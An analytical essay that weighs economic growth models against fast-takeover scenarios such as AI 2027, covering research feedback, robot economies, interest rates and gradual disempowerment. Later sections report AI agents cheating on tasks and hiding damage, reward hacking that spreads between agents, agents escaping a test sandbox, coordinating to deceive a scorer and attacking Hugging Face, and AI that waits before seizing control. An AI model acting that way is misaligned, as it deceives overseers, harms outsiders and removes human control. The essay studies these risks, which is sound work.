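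Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how useful AI would have to be in research for its progress to sustain itself without more computers or people. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Making algorithms 1 percent more efficient raises the index by about 0.065 points. If returns to research are 1, progress sustains itself only if that gain makes AI research at least 1 percent more productive. A one-point gain, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, would therefore have to make AI research about 15 percent more productive.

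The actual effect has been at most about 9 percent per point. Anthropic's best public models gained 16 points between early 2025 and mid-2026. Anthropic staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive by the end of roughly that period, which works out to 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If productivity only doubled, which is the top of the range in METR's survey of technical workers, the effect would be 4 percent per point.

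An average over more than a year doesn't show any recent increase, and the trend is upwards. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing that AI uses for internal coding grew a hundredfold in the first half of 2026. Chan and colleagues think gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. But the threshold would be higher than 15 percent if returns to research are below 1.

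Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress that the index combines. AI can become capable of more research tasks, or it can become more efficient, so that the same chips get more work done on the tasks it can already handle. Many models treat the two as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, both kinds of progress have to be fast enough. If only efficiency improves, people remain the bottleneck on the tasks AI can't do, and if AI only becomes more capable, it has to spread the same amount of computing over more tasks.

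Efficiency seems to be the tighter limit. Tadepalli estimates that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year while the research input grows 2.4 times, giving returns of 1.07, just above the threshold. The figure for capability is 3.45. Both estimates are very uncertain. When Tadepalli varies all the inputs over plausible ranges, an explosion occurs in 49 percent of the simulations, though Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The capability estimate relies on METR's time horizons, and it would be higher using METR's more recent finding that those horizons double every 3.6 months, but faster growth in capability can't make up for slow growth in efficiency.

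The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need. If that turns out to be a bottleneck, AI progress could slow down even with both figures above 1.

### Can AI invent a training method?

Productivity figures also don't show whether AI can do the most valuable part of research. Epoch AI tested this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) by asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent one by human researchers, which the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the problem. They already knew about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence that they can invent one.

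The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because it uses a successful human method that other researchers had noticed. Most human attempts to invent a better training method presumably fail too. A fairer comparison would give human teams the same task and budget.

Even so, the result fits the idea of weak links. Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. If most of that work is coding and running experiments, research could soon depend mainly on how fast people come up with ideas worth testing. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of inverting matrices, which computers do very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert. Speeding up economic growth would require automating the vast majority of such links.

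### From better AI to a bigger economy

Faster AI research might also have little effect on GDP. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, and broad abilities, which the rest of the economy can use. AI needs only the narrow abilities to speed up its own development. It could keep getting better at designing AI and proving theorems, where it can check its own work quickly, while improving only slowly at running a hospital ward.

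Anthropic's scenarios almost entirely leave out AI's effect on research in general. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 32 percent higher in 2030 than it would be without AI, but the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent higher. This is because Korinek and colleagues tie research to GDP, so research grows only as fast as the economy, however good AI becomes at science.

A rough calculation shows why this adds so little. Without AI, output per worker in the model grows by about 1.7 percent a year. In the extreme scenario, GDP during 2029 is on average about a quarter higher than it would be without AI. A quarter more research for a year adds a quarter of 1.7 percent, or about 0.4 percent, to the stock of ideas. Earlier years add even less because GDP is much closer to its level without AI.

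If AI researchers instead multiplied the world's research effort by ten for one year, the stock of ideas would grow by about 14 percent that year rather than 1.7 percent, assuming β is 3.1 and no work is duplicated. The 0.6 percent therefore follows from the assumption about how research grows, and it isn't evidence that automated research would matter little.

These scenarios assume fixed values for how much work AI can do by 2030 and how much more productive it makes that work. Nothing that happens in the model's economy can change those values, so someone who expects AI to speed up its own development would have to raise them by hand.

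## Which economic claims in fast-takeover stories survive these models?

In the best-known takeover story, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), AI speeds up its own development, a feedback that Anthropic's scenarios leave out. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project, which produced the story. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over AI research during 2027, run most of the economy by 2029 and kill nearly everyone in 2030. In an alternative ending, people keep control of AI, but robots spread about as fast. Most of the economic claims therefore don't depend on AI being misaligned, and economic models can test them separately.

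### The story's numbers

In early 2026, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress (getting more capable AI from the same computing power) 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI. The multiplier rises to three by January 2027, four in March, when AI codes better than any person, 25 in August and 50 in September. Better algorithms account for about half of AI progress and more computing power for the rest, so the fourfold speed-up roughly doubles the overall pace.

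Yearly spending on data centres doubles to $400 billion during 2025, and the stock market rises 30 percent in 2026. Late that year the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. OpenBrain releases a cheap AI remote worker in July 2027. By October, AI does 25 percent of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, and unemployment has risen by one percentage point in a year.

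Physical industry follows in 2028, when the United States and China set up special economic zones where AI plans the factories. By the end of the year they build a million robots a month. The robot economy would double in about a year on its own, and trade with the human economy makes it grow faster. By late 2029 almost nobody's work is needed, and people live on a generous basic income.

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain the research speeds in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the story. They estimate how long people alone would need to get from one milestone to the next with a fixed supply of chips.

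| Milestone | Date in the story | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 times | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25 times | 19 years |
| AI researcher far better than any person | November 2027 | 250 times | 95 years |
| Superintelligence in every field | December 2027 | 2,000 times | – |

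Nineteen years of human research would take nine months at 25 times the human pace and four weeks at 250 times. Since the speed rises along the way, the whole step takes about four months.

Kokotajlo and Lifland think a superhuman coder would make coding about a hundred times as fast, but the first speed-up in research is only fivefold because researchers still have to choose experiments and wait for chips to run them. Faster coding alone would produce a fivefold gain only if coding took up four-fifths of research time, so Kokotajlo and Lifland add up several kinds of savings.

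These figures are based mostly on judgement, as stated in a disclaimer from December 2025. The supplement's median date for superintelligence is April 2028, four months later than in the story, and its 80 percent range runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

The story is also much faster than economists' estimates of the same feedback. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates in which AI progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. In the story, a tenfold rise takes three months, from August to November 2027. OpenBrain trains its September model in about three weeks, while real companies can need three months or more.

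Kokotajlo and colleagues could reply that the economists count only the number of AI researchers, while speed-ups above 25 times rely on AI having better judgement than any person about which experiments to run. Ord similarly argues that models of efficiency give something like a lower bound, because AI could also become more intelligent. This is a fair objection, but nobody has measured how much superhuman judgement would speed up research when chips are scarce.

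### What the authors have revised

Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion had slipped to 2028 by the time *AI 2027* came out, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The story kept the 2027 date because he still thought it the single most likely year. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the original model had, largely because the project now expected smaller speed-ups before that point. A few months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

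*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, put measurable progress at about 65 percent of the pace *AI 2027* predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation was behind schedule. One of the graders later commented on the blog Second Thoughts that revenue was further ahead of the prediction and valuation was about on track.

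*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate of the overall pace of progress to between 70 and 90 percent of the story's pace. At 75 percent, automated coding would arrive in mid-2027 instead of March. But the AI Futures Project also changed its model to include the time training takes, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. The project counts two misses in the story's politics: China has not merged its AI companies into one national project, and the survey used to measure public concern about AI has shown no increase.

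These revisions concern when research speeds up, and the group still expects enormous growth afterwards. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario about what governments should do, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040 and limit robot production. World GDP still grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, according to a footnote quoted in a reader's comment. That works out to about 70 percent a year.

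### How fast could robots build more robots?

*AI 2027* supports its one-year doubling time with the example of a car factory. Tesla's Shanghai plant makes 750,000 cars a year, weighing about 1.5 million tons in total, while the plant itself probably weighs well under a million tons. This is weak evidence, because much of the steel, glass and electronics comes from other factories that the comparison leaves out.

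*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) includes suppliers in its estimate of how fast an economy could grow if robots did all the work. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, along with data on their machines and buildings. Binder then calculates the fastest possible growth rate with a method devised by John von Neumann. At that rate, physical output would double about every year, or in well under two years with construction delays.

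That is the maximum rate, for an economy that reinvests all its output. If it reinvested half, it would double every 20 months. Without fossil fuels, the shortest doubling time would be closer to two years than one.

In Korinek and Suh's model, the economy doubles only about every four years after full automation, partly because the household consumes 44 percent of output. If it consumed nothing, the economy would grow 40 percent a year with the same machines and double every 1.7 years. Even then, doubling every year would require a machine to produce its own cost in about 15 months instead of two years. The gap between the mainstream model's 18 percent growth and the story's robot economy therefore depends on how much people consume and how quickly machines pay for themselves, neither of which requires exotic physics.

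The doubling time describes an economy that robots already run, but today's economy has very few robots. Binder expects total production to take several years to double at first, because the machine tools for building robots are also scarce. Electricity generation would double in about four years, then again in another two.

The story's figure of a million robots a month is reasonable, since American factories already build about that many cars. At $30,000 each, a price Binder uses as an example, a year's production would cost $360 billion, or about 1 percent of American GDP. The date is harder to support because Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that superintelligent managers could convert factories about five times as fast as governments did in the Second World War, which can't be tested with an economic model.

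In the story, robots have filled the zones and large parts of the ocean by early 2030, so the robot economy must be at least as large as today's American economy. If it doubled every year by reinvesting all its output, and outside investors added $3 trillion a year, it would take nearly three and a half years to reach that size. To get there in two years, investors would have to add about $10 trillion a year, close to 30 percent of American GDP. Buying existing factories and raising money from other countries would help, but the story still looks a year or two too fast, even if the AI arrives on schedule.

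### Bottlenecks and adoption

GDP in the story is "ballooning" by December 2027, before the robots exist. AI can then do physical work only by directing people, so physical tasks limit output. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, even infinitely productive cognitive work raises GDP by only 19 to 50 percent if tasks are strong complements and the capital stock is unchanged. That would be an extraordinary gain within a year or two, but it would happen only once, and growth could not continue at that rate until machines did the physical work too.

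Once there are enough robots, a few remaining human tasks matter much less. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, everyone could move to that task, and production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. Output could also grow many times over in Korinek and Suh's example of jobs reserved for people.

Slow adoption is a bigger problem for the 2027 dates. In the story, AI does a quarter of remote jobs three months after the cheap remote worker is released. That is about 8 percent of all human work if half of cognitive work is remote, and 16 percent if all of it is. Even in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI does only about 7 percent of all human work at the start of 2028.

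The story's one-percentage-point rise in unemployment is easier to believe, because it is close to the rise of about 0.8 points in Anthropic's substantial scenario, where AI does 12 percent of human work by 2030. A much quicker change would probably cause more unemployment, because workers would have less time to find other jobs.

Adoption matters less in the special economic zones, since new factories have no old routines to change. Binder also expects AI workers to spread more like skilled immigrants than like cars or trains. But economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues pointed out that power plants, data centres and robot factories take many years to build, which delays new firms too.

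| Claim in *AI 2027* | Model or evidence | What it would require | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research is 25 times as fast in August 2027 and 250 times in November | Chan and colleagues; Ord | High returns to research, small experiments, and training in weeks | Direction supported, speed weakened |
| Data-centre spending reaches $400 billion a year | Korinek and colleagues leave this spending out | Fast-growing revenue, which AI companies have had | Untouched |
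| AI does 25% of remote jobs by October 2027, and unemployment rises by one point | Korinek and colleagues | Firms adopting AI at least as fast as in the extreme scenario | Job losses plausible, date weakened |
| GDP is "ballooning" by December 2027 | Jones and Tonetti | Almost immediate adoption, then automation of physical work | Weakened |
| A million robots a month by the end of 2028 | Binder | About 1% of GDP a year, and very fast conversion of factories | Scale supported, date weakened |
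| The robot economy doubles in about a year | Binder; Korinek and Suh | Full automation, with nearly all output reinvested | Supported |
| Robots have outgrown their zones by early 2030 | Binder | Outside investment of around $10 trillion a year | Weakened |
| Almost nobody's work is needed by late 2029 | Korinek and Suh | Automation outrunning the growth of capital | Mechanism supported, date weakened |
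| People receive a generous basic income | Korinek and Suh | A government able and willing to tax capital | Affordable, politics untouched |
| AI gains control before the boom | None | No particular rate of growth | Untouched |

### Where the models favour the stories

Growth above 15 percent a year now appears in mainstream economics, both in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios and in Anthropic's extreme scenario, which assumes no rapid progress in robots. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk 2026) reports that published forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade run from 0.1 to 30 percent. This range doesn't make the high forecasts likely, but standard models produce unprecedented growth rates once machines do enough of the work, so critics can't reject a story just because it includes such rates.

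Wages can also collapse before automation is complete, as they do in both of Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios. People in a takeover story could therefore lose most of their bargaining power while AI still had obvious gaps in its abilities.

In the story, displaced workers pour into the new zones in 2028 because the pay is so high. This less obvious detail also survives the models. Binder thinks more people might work in factories during the boom, and in Anthropic's extreme scenario wages outside cognitive occupations rise by a third. Pay for building robots can be high and later collapse, because the robots end the labour shortage that made it high.

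The models also help explain why governments and companies might hand over control to AI. RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* compares an economy that uses AI only as a tool with one that lets autonomous agents work. The second grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average (the median difference is 2.6) and is nearly four times as large by 2045. The calculation assumes that developers solve alignment, so it measures the incentive to allow autonomy but doesn't estimate what people would get from a misaligned system.

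### Do interest rates rule out a takeoff soon?

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed a test of short timelines that uses financial markets. They published the argument in 2023 and developed it in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. Either belief should raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. In the usual formula,

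real interest rate = ρ + η × g + x

where g is expected growth, x is the yearly risk of extinction, and ρ and η stand for impatience and the preference for steady consumption, as in Korinek and Suh's growth formula. With their value of 2 for η, a rise in expected growth from 2 to 18 percent adds 32 percentage points. Long-term real rates in the United States were below 2 percent in early 2023, so Chow and colleagues concluded that markets were not expecting transformative AI soon, whether aligned or not. They also found that real rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth, which supports the link the argument needs.

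Share prices are a less reliable signal. Faster growth raises future profits, but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today, and the companies that gain most may not be publicly traded. The stock market could rise 30 percent, as it does in the story, without investors expecting anything like the story's ending.

The test is less sensitive than the formula suggests, because a bond's price averages over possible futures. Suppose there is some chance that, before the bond matures, people become so rich that its payment hardly matters to them, or that everyone dies. At worst, the bond is worth nothing in those futures. This limits how much the yield can rise:

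| Chance of a boom or extinction before the bond matures | Largest rise in a 10-year real yield | Largest rise in a 30-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't see a 50 percent chance of a takeoff within ten years, but weak evidence about whether they see a 10 percent chance, because ordinary changes in government borrowing or inflation risk could hide a one-percentage-point effect on rates.

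Another objection is that the formula assumes one representative household that gets richer. Workers who expect wages to collapse have a strong reason to save more now, because households without capital would lose the most. If most savers feared for their wages, their extra saving would push interest rates down.

Markets may also be wrong. A trader who correctly predicts extinction can't collect, so the bet pays only if other investors change their minds in time. Chow and colleagues can reply that most early bets pay off this way, and that anyone confident in a takeoff could borrow cheaply now. But in *AI 2027*, only a few hundred people and some Chinese spies know what OpenBrain's best systems can do in early 2027. Prices can't reflect what those people know unless they trade on it or talk. The asset-price argument is a reason to doubt confident short timelines, but it is little help in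 predicting what would happen if AI did reach those abilities.

### Would GDP give any warning?

Kokotajlo answered many of the economic objections to fast takeover years before writing the story. In a December 2020 post, *Against GDP as a Metric for Timelines and Takeoff Speeds*, he argued that people who want to prevent a catastrophe should care about the point of no return, after which they can no longer change the outcome, and that this point could come before growth speeds up. Among other things, he criticized Paul Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one.

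Taking power depends on having abilities that opponents lack, which GDP doesn't measure. *AI 2027* mentions Hernán Cortés, who fled the Aztec capital, allied with rival cities and returned with largely native armies to destroy it. Cortés needed allies more than a larger economy. An AI system that was very good at hacking, strategy or persuasion might likewise gain control by using other people's money, soldiers and institutions.

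Faster research inside one company would barely show in GDP either. National accounts generally value a firm's in-house research at its cost. If OpenBrain's research becomes 50 times as fast while its spending on wages and computers stays the same, measured GDP hardly changes. Chan and colleagues warn that companies use their newest systems internally first, so outsiders might not see how much research those companies have automated.

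The story's timeline fits this reasoning. In September 2027, researchers find signs that OpenBrain's AI is working against them, and in October a committee votes to keep using it. Unemployment has risen by only one percentage point by then, about as much as in Anthropic's substantial scenario. December 2027 is probably the last month in which people could have kept control. The robot boom comes in 2028 and the killing in 2030, so a government that waited for the growth figures would have acted too late.

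GDP can also miss large changes for more ordinary reasons. Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026) gives the example of broadcast television, which changed family life but hardly showed up in the statistics. Binder avoids GDP because the prices of goods would plunge if machines made everything. Physical output is a better guide to military power, for instance, because a drone is still useful to an army after its price falls.

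Kokotajlo seems right that growth need not come before a takeover. How long GDP could stay uninformative depends on how far ahead the leading company is. OpenBrain's rivals are only months behind and sell their systems. If AI progress is steady, the wider economy soon gets something nearly as good as OpenBrain's system, and revenue and employment would give some warning. In September 2027, however, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so a two-month lead equals more than eight years of progress at the old pace. Kokotajlo's argument is therefore strongest if there is an intelligence explosion, which is the part of the story with the weakest evidence.

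Economic models remain useful even if the reply is correct, because AI systems that had gained control would still need people for a while. Astral Codex Ten dates a possible move against humanity to 2030 at the earliest because AI must first automate enough of the economy to survive without us. Until then, people run the power plants and chip factories. This period lasts about two years in the story, but Binder's figures and the investment calculation above suggest three or more. People could use that time only if they realised they had lost control, which they don't in the story.

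The models also show which figures might move before GDP. Faster research needs money, chips and electricity, and companies have to buy the chips and electricity from the rest of the economy. The AI Futures Project now uses revenue as one of its three ways to forecast automated coding. Revenue at the leading company has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report how much of their research is done by AI and how fast their algorithms improve. Those reports would measure the speed-up in research directly.

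## What do the scenarios assume away about misaligned AI?

In *AI 2027*, misaligned AI gains control before the robot boom begins. Neither scenario set has an equation in which that could happen. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that their framework omits "catastrophic risks, political economy considerations, business cycles, and possible financial market disruptions" and that any of these could matter in any scenario. The equations contain four assumptions about who is in charge, which show how the omission affects the results.

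### How the equations keep people in charge

Korinek and Suh's model and the 2026 model both treat machines as having no aims of their own. Korinek and Suh's task equation adds capital and labour together, so a unit of rented capital always produces a unit of the task the firm wanted, and the firm never has to check. In the 2026 model, automating a contract review makes it cheaper by a fixed percentage, and the customer still gets a contract review.

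In these scenarios, all the income from machines goes to people. In the 2024 model it goes to the household that owns the capital, and in the 2026 model it goes to "capital's owners". No AI system keeps what it earns or diverts money from the firm that rents it.

In the models, property rights also hold however little people's work is worth. In the 2024 model with fixed capital, the labour share is 18 percent when wages collapse. If output then grew by 18 percent a year, the labour share would be about 3 percent ten years later. The household's claim to its machines would still be as secure as it was when the labour share was 66 percent. In every scenario of the 2026 model, the government likewise keeps taxing households to pay for research.

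Finally, people decide what the economy is for. In Korinek and Suh's model, the capital stock grows each year by

Y − δK − C

which is output minus worn-out machines minus consumption. The household chooses C to make its own life as good as possible, so every machine exists for the sake of somebody's consumption now or later. Nobody chooses how fast the automation index rises, but firms choose whether to use the machines. In the extension where a government slows automation, the machines stay out of the reserved tasks.

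A small change to these assumptions can lead to a very different outcome. Suppose that after full automation AI systems own 1 percent of all capital, perhaps because the law lets a company without human shareholders keep its profits. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, the household's capital grows by 18 percent a year, while AI systems that consumed nothing could grow theirs by 40 percent. They would own half of all capital after about 21 years without breaking any law. The household would still get richer at the same rate, and overall economic growth would speed up.

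The assumptions can fail in three different ways. AI can do its work unreliably, which is an economic cost. People can gradually lose influence even if every AI system follows instructions. AI systems can also take control suddenly.

### Cheating as a cost of using AI

Firms already deal with unreliable workers and software, so unreliable AI is the easiest of these to fit into the models. The most important failure is cheating, in which an AI agent makes a task look finished without doing it properly, or breaks a rule to finish it. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the security company Gray Swan, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In early December 2026, the rate was 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports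 that the highest rate was 62.8 percent, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent assigned to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

The rates are imprecise because there are so few scenarios. Claude Opus 5.5's rate was 4.1 percent, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The rates are also a poor guide to how often AI cheats in an ordinary office, but they do show how much the rate can vary between models that firms might buy.

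The 2026 model's substantial scenario can serve as a base for an example. With its gain per task, work that costs $100 when a person does it costs $64 with AI. The rest of the numbers are invented:

- A cheat that nobody detects costs $50 on half of this work, $500 on another 40 percent and $5,000 on the remaining tenth.
- Having a person check the AI's work costs $10 per task and catches nine cheats in ten. A person then redoes the task for $100.
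- For each kind of work, firms choose whichever is cheapest: a person, unchecked AI or checked AI.

If p is the cheating rate and L the loss from an undetected cheat, the expected costs of a task are

unchecked AI: 64 + p × L

checked AI: 64 + 10 + p × (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × L)

If AI cheats on 8 percent of tasks and each undetected cheat costs $500, unchecked AI costs $104 per task, compared with $100 for a person. Checked AI costs $85, so firms use it, but they save $15 per task instead of the $36 they would save if AI never cheated. If an undetected cheat costs $5,000, even checked AI costs $121, so firms leave that work to people and the diffusion share falls.

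| Cheating rate | Diffusion share | Average gain where firms use AI (logarithm) | Gain in TFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.45 | 3.2% |
| 0.8% | 40% | 0.40 | 2.9% |
| 8.0% | 36% | 0.29 | 1.9% |
| 62.8% | 20% | 0.05 | 0.2% |

With these invented losses, the lowest measured cheating rate barely matters, while the highest removes nearly the whole gain.

Losses in practice do seem very uneven. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects public complaints about AI agents. Of its 3,607 reports, 79 percent describe no real damage or a recoverable loss, and 3.4 percent describe irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and many harmless cases probably go unreported. In the example, the riskiest tenth of the work accounts for more than two thirds of the expected loss if nobody checks anything.

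Firms in the example also know the cheating rate. If they believed it was zero when it was really 8 percent, they would use unchecked AI for everything, and the average task would cost $122, more than when people did the work. GDP might not reflect this for a while, because a faked contract review is counted like a real one until somebody relies on it. Evaluators can miss cheating too. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute treats its measured rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may overlook cases.

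The assumption that AIs cheat at a constant rate is doubtful. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that cheating spreads, based on 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent still cheated. The cheating also carried over to new problems. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

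Suppose a firm gives AI 1,000 tasks a day and the AI cheats on 8 percent of them on average. If the cheats are independent, there will be between about 60 and 100 on nearly every day, and the firm can plan for them. If one cheat makes others more likely, the same average could mean almost none for weeks and then hundreds in an afternoon, so last month's inspections would be a poor guide to today's risk.

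Misaligned AI can also harm people who never rented it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Faisal describes how roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration…* (August 2026) found that about 700 of them joined the attack.

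When outsiders bear the loss, firms have too little reason to check the AI's work. Suppose a firm bears only $200 of the $5,000 loss on the riskiest work. With a cheating rate of 8 percent, it saves $20 per task by using unchecked AI, while other people lose $384 on average. The diffusion share then doesn't fall, although it should, and Korinek and Suh's result that the market outcome is the best possible no longer holds.

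The 2026 model already includes part of the cost of unreliable AI. Its gains per task come from field trials and studies of firms, in which workers presumably spent time correcting the mistakes they noticed. Its diffusion share also reflects firms' existing distrust of AI. Subtracting the whole cost would therefore count some of it twice. The missing part is mostly the cost of failures that nobody noticed in the trials, that spread, or that hurt outsiders. Users of Anthropic's interactive guide can roughly allow for these failures by entering lower values for the gain per task and for adoption.

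### Can people lose influence if AI does what they ask?

Even perfectly reliable AI could leave people with little say. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems have also always needed people to function, so whoever ran them had to keep people fed, trained and reasonably cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this need matters more than the deliberate steering, and that its importance is hard to appreciate because nobody has seen an economy without it.

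A company run by AI doesn't have to offer terms that employees will accept, and it has no employees who can slow down a plan they object to. Managers who insist on reviewing every decision will be slower than competitors who let AI decide, so competition favours less careful companies. Minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes add to the pressure to replace people, because they make people more expensive and hardly apply to AI. People also have less reason to learn a skill that machines may soon have, which makes them easier to replace.

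Governments have depended on their citizens for taxes, administration and armies. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence was a main reason states became more responsive to the people they ruled. The dependence could fade. By a rough calculation, a government that taxed wages and capital income at the same rate would get 60 percent of its revenue from workers today, 45 percent in Anthropic's extreme scenario, and about 3 percent ten years after the wage collapse described above.

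These changes reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profit on lobbying and persuasion, and the resulting laws make further replacement easier. This can happen without any AI system disobeying anyone, so Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each system follow its developers' intentions isn't enough to prevent it.

Kulveit and colleagues illustrate their argument with a simple chart of a wage collapse, modelled on Korinek and Suh's simulations. Korinek and Suh's household still lives well after the collapse because it owns capital, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would keep control over what the capital is used for.

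They distinguish between relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but direct a shrinking share of the economy, and absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The earlier example of AI systems that own 1 percent of capital is relative disempowerment. It need not harm anyone's living standards as long as more machines can always be built. But AI systems that owned most of the capital could outbid people for land and energy, which are harder to expand, and people could become poorer even as the economy boomed.

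Owning capital is one possible defence, and Kulveit and colleagues accept that it could keep people well off. A retired shareholder does no work for a company but can still help vote out its directors. Investors in index funds already delegate almost every business decision. Delegating to AI would be similar as long as owners could tell when something was wrong and replace the system responsible. But Kulveit and colleagues think AI would work too fast, and on too large a scale, for people to oversee it closely. The defence therefore relies on AI being honest with its owners, and it protects only people who own capital.

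Law could protect the owners' claims, and people who own a lot of AI would want courts that defend property. But courts need officials and police to carry out their judgments, and these people can refuse an unlawful order. If AI did their jobs, any refusal would depend on what its developers had built into it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments have seized property and revoked rights even when they needed their populations.

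Voting seems to deserve more confidence. Most American pensioners don't work, yet they keep Social Security and Medicare, partly because they vote. Influence can therefore outlast a person's usefulness as a worker. But pensioners live in a state that still needs most of its other citizens, and no democracy has ever needed almost none of its citizens. The nearest comparison is countries that live on oil revenue. Many are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. If the comparison holds, it matters a great deal whether people have secure political rights and a claim on capital income before their work loses its value.

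The argument may also underestimate resistance. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress while people lose influence. Millions of people who lose their livelihoods but still vote and run the power stations might well interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies and governments would by then have strong reasons, and better tools, to keep people from organising. Neither side has evidence from a comparable case, so gradual disempowerment is best regarded as a serious possibility of unknown likelihood.

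*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one route to gradual loss of control in which people lose their jobs and can't afford basic needs, so it recommends meeting those needs. A basic income, one of the remedies economists usually suggest, would block that route. But it would also make people rely on the state when the state least needed them, so its value would depend on how hard it would be for a later government to withdraw it.

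### Sudden loss of control

A model can represent cheating by lowering the gain per task, and it could represent gradual disempowerment by letting the household's share of capital income shrink. Sudden loss of control is harder to represent. In both scenario sets, AI's abilities follow smooth paths, and people own the machines throughout every simulation. A takeover would suddenly change the rules of the economy, at a time that depends on abilities and plans that aren't among the inputs.

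A takeover can't be treated as a cheat with an enormous L in the formulas above, because a firm learns its cheating rate from many small losses and pays for them out of many successes. Nobody could do that with an irreversible loss of control. An AI system waiting for a good opportunity might also behave perfectly until it acted, so its measured cheating rate would be close to zero. If one economy had reliable AI and another had AI that would seize control in late 2029, all the inputs and GDP could be identical in both until the takeover.

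The attack on Hugging Face shows on a small scale that agents can quickly move from an assigned task to something nobody asked for, and can coordinate without permission. It is weak evidence about takeovers, because METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored, which is very different from seeking lasting power. Still, nobody could have predicted the attack from productivity or employment figures.

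Economists can add a yearly probability of catastrophe to a growth model, but neither scenario set does so. The omission is most noticeable in Anthropic's extreme scenario, which Anthropic thinks would probably require self-improving AI. The AI takeover in *AI 2027* also depends on self-improving AI.

### When does the omission matter?

Korinek and colleagues have a good defence for leaving out an AI takeover, because a model should isolate one question. A guess about the chance of a takeover would have dominated the results, and readers would have learned little about matters such as how the supply of capital affects wages.

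This defence works if the omitted danger is about equally large in all the cases being compared. A budget office can ignore the risk of war when it compares two income tax rates, because the tax hardly affects that risk. But Anthropic's scenarios differ in how much work AI can do, how widely firms use it and how much it does without a person. The danger of losing control plausibly grows with all of these, so we can't ignore it when we compare the scenarios. It is probably greatest in the one with the highest GDP.

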